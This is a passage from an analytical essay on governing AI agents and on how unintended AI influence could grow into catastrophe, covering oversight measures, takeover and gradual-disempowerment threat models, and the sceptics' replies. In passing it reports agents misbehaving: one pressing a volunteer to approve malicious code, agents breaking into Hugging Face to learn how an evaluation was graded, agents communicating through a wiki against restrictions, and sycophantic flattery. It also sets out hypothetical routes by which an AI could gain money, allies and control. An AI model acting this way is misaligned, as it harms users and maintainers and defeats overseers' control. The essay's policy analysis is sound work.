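In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing agents to obey the law themselves. Such an agent would consider its own planned actions as well as what the user seems to want. This would help in cases where nobody asked for harm, because an act such as hacking a government portal is illegal whatever the reason. As Krook describes the proposal, developers could have a duty to build agents this way, and companies that deploy a lawless agent could be strictly liable.

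However, an agent can know a rule and not follow it, as Mythos 5 did in the replays. An agent can also obey the law and still annoy people in many ways. Mona's late-night messages to the baristas might have been legal, but a human manager would have been wise to wait until morning.

### Limits that work whatever the aim

Operators can also restrict what an agent can do. A bank can decline any payment above $50 without knowing why the agent attempted it. Likewise, a network that lets agents reach only approved websites would have kept the UK AI Security Institute's agents away from the volunteer's project, even if they had concluded that he was fictional.

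A limit on contacts can be surprisingly effective. If one person in a thousand would agree to a request, an agent that writes to 5,000 people will almost certainly find somebody who does. If it can write to only 50, the chance falls to

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

But the limit has to apply to the whole task. An agent that may contact 50 new people every day can reach 5,000 in 100 days, so a daily limit mainly gives the operator more time to notice.

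Spending limits restrict hiring in much the same way. With $300, the bookshop's agent can pay either 60 people $5 each or six people $50 each. Money is a poor measure of harm, though, because the announcement about the novelist cost nothing and drew 200 people. An operator worried about what the agent writes has to limit its messages and public posts as well as its payments.

Human approval works best when the person approving knows something the agent doesn't. The owner would have spotted the false announcement at once, since she knew no novelist had agreed to come. She might not have noticed anything wrong with an invitation sent to a reading group whose members the agent had already emailed six times. The browser agents that ask for approval only before logins and payments would not have shown her either one.

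Krook doubts that people can supervise agents that make hundreds of decisions. Approving each one would make work very slow, and people who approve things all day tend to stop reading them. It is also hard to say in advance which steps matter, because an email can be a routine reply or a leak of confidential data. One compromise is to require approval whenever the agent first contacts or pays a stranger, and whenever it changes its message. The owner could then approve one invitation and a list of 500 recipients in a few minutes. The agent could answer their questions without asking her, but it would need her approval to add a novelist to the list. These checks would slow the agent a little, which some businesses will dislike when their competitors' agents don't have to wait.

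Approval also creates a record of who decided. Someone who approves an action can be liable for it, which gives them a reason to review it first. The record can also hide how the decision came about. A human at Andon Labs approved the dismissal of Luna's employee, but only after the company had twice nudged the agent towards recommending it. A form marked "approved by a human" would have omitted those nudges.

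The AI Act separately requires systems to be designed so that people know they are interacting with an AI, and this duty doesn't depend on anyone's motives either. Disclosure gives people the chance to refuse, which some applicants to Luna's shop might have wanted. It is a much weaker defence against persuasion, because persuasion worked in the voter experiments even on people who expected it. Disclosure also leaves out the purpose of a request. A person offered €9 to walk in circles learns more from being told that the task is for a named person's art project than from a label that says "AI".

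### Finding the operator

Most of these legal remedies can only be applied to a person or company. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that enforcement matters more than whether an AI counts as a legal person. She points out that for two thousand years the law has given legal personality to things that aren't human, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Each had human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act in the world without any legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human behind them.

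One remedy is to give each agent an identifier that leads back to its operator. Krook discusses a version in which all of one person's agents belong to a single legal entity that can sign contracts and pay fines. This would help with agents that copy themselves or split a task, since they would all share one bank balance. He objects that a user whose identifier is blocked could create another. Requiring a verified name or a deposit for each identifier would make this much less of a problem.

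Someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer could leave out the identifier. They would still need a bank, a marketplace or a social media company to reach most people, and these already keep accounts for their users. So it may be more practical to attach the record to the account than to the model. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, but the agent published its proposal through one GitHub account.

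Records like these could also expose people with good reasons to be anonymous, such as an employee who uses an agent to report a crime. A platform could release the operator's name only to a court. This would be enough for most purposes, since a worker who hasn't been paid only needs somebody to claim against.

JURIST's commentary asks who owes the worker when an agent posts the job. Ayres and Balkin would say the operator, and they cite a Connecticut law under which software can make a binding contract even if no person knew its terms. The operator would then owe the money whether the agent cheated the worker deliberately or failed to pay by mistake. Many listings on RentAHuman ask workers for proof of identity, and the site could reasonably ask the same of the people whose agents hire them.

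## Could unintended influence grow into a catastrophe?

A shop can limit how many strangers its agent contacts, but a popular chatbot doesn't have to contact anyone, because people come to it. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and seriously misleads one in 10,000 of them:

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100,000 people

An AI could realistically affect 100,000 people. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, AI safety incidents now affect millions of users worldwide. But the number of people affected is a poor guide to how severe the harm was. Bengio calls an outcome catastrophic if a large fraction of humanity dies, or if human rights and democracy suffer severe damage. Misleading 100,000 people could fall far short of either.

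### When many small harms add up

The severity of the harm to each person matters most. If 100,000 people each waste an evening, as the bookshop's guests did, they lose a lot of time in total but soon recover, whereas many could die if the same number stopped taking a medicine they need.

It also matters whether the effects point in the same direction. Suppose a chatbot changes how 100,000 people vote in a referendum. If each is as likely to switch to yes as to no, the changes nearly cancel out, with a typical net movement of about √100,000 ≈ 316 people. If they all switch the same way, the net movement is 100,000. Human advisers make different mistakes, so their effects partly cancel, but one model may make the same mistake with everybody. OpenAI's sycophantic update changed ChatGPT's replies for all its users within days. Sycophancy is a mixed case, because a model that agrees with everyone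 pushes people further in the direction each was already going, which could make a country angrier without helping either side win a vote.

Finally, influencing a single person can be enough if many others depend on what that person does. The volunteer whom Claude Mythos 5 pressed to approve malicious code was in this position, because other people install his software.

### People as a means to something else

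Researchers have two main accounts of how influence could become catastrophic. In one, a very capable system pursues a goal that conflicts with human interests and uses people to achieve it. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a system could gain people's trust, acquire money, influence important decision-makers and form coalitions with humans and other AI systems. The system could seek money and allies without wanting to hurt anybody, because they are useful for almost any purpose.

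Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, give two early examples on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book. When OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had only flattered them and had not been trying to recruit supporters. In the other, a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

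These examples show that software without a plan can get crowds to act, but they are weaker evidence that it could command them. The parade-goers wanted to see a parade, and customers have also campaigned for discontinued soft drinks. The people in these examples did not make major sacrifices or put themselves in danger for a machine.

In early versions of the takeover story, such as one by Yudkowsky quoted in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, an AI pays or tricks someone into doing laboratory work without understanding its purpose. One commenter on that forum post parodied the story with an AI in 1920 that takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone, to mock the assumption that the AI has future technology while everyone else stays in the present. Another asked whether an AI that ran a company would really control it, or would only be free to do what people expect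 of a chief executive. It could negotiate a merger, but its staff would presumably refuse to start making chemical weapons.

Bengio suggests breaking the risk into four events and estimating each one:

- A: within ten years, we know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: someone deliberately gives such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- C: someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
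- D: existing defences protect us anyway.

The probabilities of B and C assume that A is true, and the probability of D assumes that A and at least one of B and C are true. Bengio's estimate is

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

B is about deliberate misuse, so setting P(B) to zero leaves only unintended catastrophes. The formula then becomes P(A) × P(C) × (1 − P(D)). The table below uses invented values of 80% for A and 30% for C.

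| Chance that defences hold | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.24% |

Two people who agree about how AI will develop can therefore differ fiftyfold about the danger, just because they disagree about defences.

The evidence that AI has the skills to gain real power is mixed. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion among these skills. Models already persuade strangers in text better than human experts do, though the effects mostly fade. They are much worse at running an organisation, as shown by Mona, the AI that struggled to manage a café's baristas. A system that took over through hired people would have to manage thousands of them and be much better at it than Mona.

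For C, there is plenty of evidence that agents misbehave, but less that they have lasting goals of their own. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described current models as pursuing something like the appearance of success at a task, driven by a mix of motives that worked in training. The post doesn't attribute this to coherent bad goals or intentional sabotage, but predicts that the problem would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it.

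The hacking of Hugging Face fits this description. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke in to find out how an evaluation was grading them, according to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). An agent that wants a good grade has little reason to spend years building a secret network of employees. However, OpenAI's agents also used an old wiki site to communicate with each other despite restrictions on doing so. The takeover scenario involves cooperation between systems, and these agents cooperated to some extent without a grand aim.

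D depends partly on people noticing, and a bigger scheme gives more people the chance to notice. If one recruit in a thousand would report something suspicious, a scheme with 1,000 recruits has a 37% chance of escaping any report, but one with 10,000 has a chance of only about one in 22,000. A large scheme that relies on unwitting workers would therefore be hard to keep secret, as long as someone acts on the reports. But people can only report work that looks suspicious to them. One commenter on the takeover post imagined an AI that does nothing anyone would report. It just gives excellent advice, and organisations that follow the advice outgrow those that don't, until the AI effectively runs the world.

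### Losing influence without a takeover

The other account doesn't require any system to seek power. *Managing AI Risks* points out that AI systems won't have to plot for influence "if it is freely handed over". Companies, governments and armies may feel forced to use AI widely and cut back on expensive human checks to avoid being overtaken by rivals.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because these systems need people to do the work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending, much of it from wages, makes up about 70% of the economy. The paper argues that if AI did most of the work, people would lose some of their ability to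 steer these systems, and institutions would have less reason to look after people.

This could weaken people's bargaining power. Suppose a government collects $80 of every $100 in tax from workers and $20 from companies that run AI systems. If half the workers go on strike and pay nothing, the government loses $40 of every $100. If workers pay only $10 of every $100, the same strike costs it $5. People would still have a legal right to strike, but the government would lose little money by ignoring them.

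Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but decide less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The researchers think this could eventually lead to human extinction. They also argue that making each AI system do what its designers intended wouldn't be enough to prevent it. A thousand companies could each have an obedient system, and competition could still push them to remove people from their decisions.

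Persuasion could make this worse. Harmful ideologies have historically been limited because they needed living people to spread them, and communities that adopted the most destructive ones tended to fail. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could keep spreading an idea however much it hurt the people who believed it. They also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence public opinion and regulation, which would make it harder for voters to reverse the change.

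Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to develop training on human feedback, described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. A system can learn to persuade Bob by trial and error because it can measure whether he was persuaded, but it can't learn to help him this way because nobody can easily measure whether he made a good choice. Christiano expects AI to improve much faster at measurable tasks. For example, a police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them, or investors might rely on advisers that only make them feel they are having an impact. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

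He also describes a more sudden ending. Training might produce systems that seek influence, which would be hard to tell from helpful ones because being useful is a good way to gain influence. They would behave well until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack left society too weak to recover from many automated systems failing together. This combines both accounts, since people hand over control voluntarily and then can't take it back.

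*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It is hard to prevent because there is no single system to switch off. Much of the protection would have to come from managing how society uses AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

For this account to be right, AI has to, among other things, replace most human work instead of just helping with it. That hasn't happened yet. In 2026, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists and prominent sceptics of catastrophic AI risk, pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that American unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. These figures don't rule out a later collapse,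 because in one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation.

For this to end in catastrophe, institutions would also have to stop caring for people they no longer need. Governments already pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again, which suggests that votes and moral beliefs also influence what governments do. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that today's workers fund those pensions and expect to receive pensions themselves. Oil states may be a better comparison, because their governments depend less on taxing workers. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, but many other oil states are not democracies. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a loss of citizens' economic leverage, at least for some decades.

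*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like this for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A long pause would give voters and regulators time to adapt, and people might keep the jobs that machines still did badly.

### Friction, refusal and rival systems

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the main sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, which brought few productivity gains for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. They expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are over two years old, but the difference between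 trying a tool and depending on it still matters.

They also doubt that anyone would give a dangerously literal system much power. If a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster, people would stop using it long before anyone would put it in charge of a factory. This is a good argument about failures that people can see, but it is weaker for failures that people like, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

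Another obstacle is that people can refuse to do what an AI asks. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Existing experiments don't settle whether they're right, because the participants risked very little. Nobody has shown that a model is better than an experienced fraudster at persuading people to hand over their savings.

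Narayanan and Kapoor think competition can reward safety. Cruise and Uber took more risks with self-driving cars than their rival Waymo, and both did worse as businesses. But they acknowledge that social media turned out differently, because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm and regulators were slow to act. The harm from unintended persuasion looks much more like that of social media than that of a car crash. If a chatbot slowly makes a million people more suspicious of their neighbours, there is no single event for investigators to examine.

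The sceptics expect AI to gradually worsen problems such as inequality, concentration of power and the erosion of trust, but think these are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mostly about whether people could still recover.

Slow adoption is also a weaker defence against a system that uses people to reach its goals. In their 2026 essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. They are writing about human attackers, but the same is true of an AI agent acting by itself, which needs only a few accounts and some money. Against such attacks, they rely on resilience, which includes finding weaknesses before attackers do and protecting places such as schools, hospitals and power grids.

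Bengio accepts that a diverse set of safe AIs of similar ability could help counter a dangerous one. He worries most about a sudden discovery that puts one system too far ahead for the others to counter. Rival systems offer less protection against gradual disempowerment, because competition drives people to hand over decisions to AI.

### How fast things moved in 2026

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues against the sceptics that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that many of them don't wait for their institutions. In one study it cites, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, although hospitals were still cautious about official AI tools. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week.

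These figures measure how often people use AI, not how much they defer to it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision, but the advice can influence it. If thousands of doctors consult the same model, they may all get the same wrong advice. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the sceptics are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. People can start confiding in a chatbot immediately, even though a factory can take years to reorganise around AI.

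The biggest challenge to the sceptics is that AI is speeding up its own development. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses a November report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently made about as much progress in one year as they would have made in two at the earlier pace, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Salvaggio is wary of the report because Anthropic commissioned it shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted the most useful evidence. METR also described its estimate as very uncertain.

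Faster progress on tests doesn't remove the obstacles to using AI in real work. In the same month, Mona's café still wasn't making a profit. But most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe come from hospitals, factories and regulators, and an AI company faces few of them when it uses its own models. Piper (2026) reports in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic both intend to hand most of their research to AI, with people eventually reading results and reviewing reports. These companies are deliberately transferring influence to AI, and they build the systems that other people use.

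Kapoor and Narayanan note that the year's incidents intensified concern about AI safety and that calls to slow development have multiplied. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has asked the industry to "pace the frontier" because he fears that safety work isn't keeping up. His call for a slowdown seems unlikely to be a sales tactic, though a company head might exaggerate the power of his product. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take seriously the idea that machines will soon far exceed human abilities. Their concern is a good reason to investigate, but it is weaker evidence about persuasion and paid work in particular, since a system that capable might have easier ways to get what it wanted.

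### What would change people's minds?

In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the comparison with earlier technologies "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI rapidly improving itself. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) writes that both camps expect AI systems to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, unless much stronger AI arrives first. An agent that ran an ordinary business reliably for a year before then would be important evidence that AI was developing faster than the sceptics expect.

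| What to watch | Would support the worry | Would support the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running businesses | They make money without a backer or constant human repairs | Mistakes like Mona's continue |
| Requests that cost people a lot | Many people comply after months of contact | Most people refuse when their savings or safety are at risk |
| Misbehaving agents | They pursue aims that outlast their tasks | Their misbehaviour ends with the task, and people catch it sooner |
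| Labour's share of American income | It falls well below 60% | It stays near 60% |
| Companies that keep human checks | They lose to rivals that drop them | They do as well or better |

Some of these signs are easy to misread. A few years of steady wages wouldn't rule out a later collapse. Fewer incidents might mean that agents had become safer or just better at avoiding detection. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may see no medium-sized failures to warn them before a very large one.

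A more direct test would be whether people can still manage without AI. A tax office could switch off its AI systems for a day each year, much as a hospital tests its backup generator. If the staff got through the day slowly but safely, they could still take back control. If the office had to cancel the test because nobody remembered how to do the work, it would have found a dependence on AI that its productivity figures had not shown.
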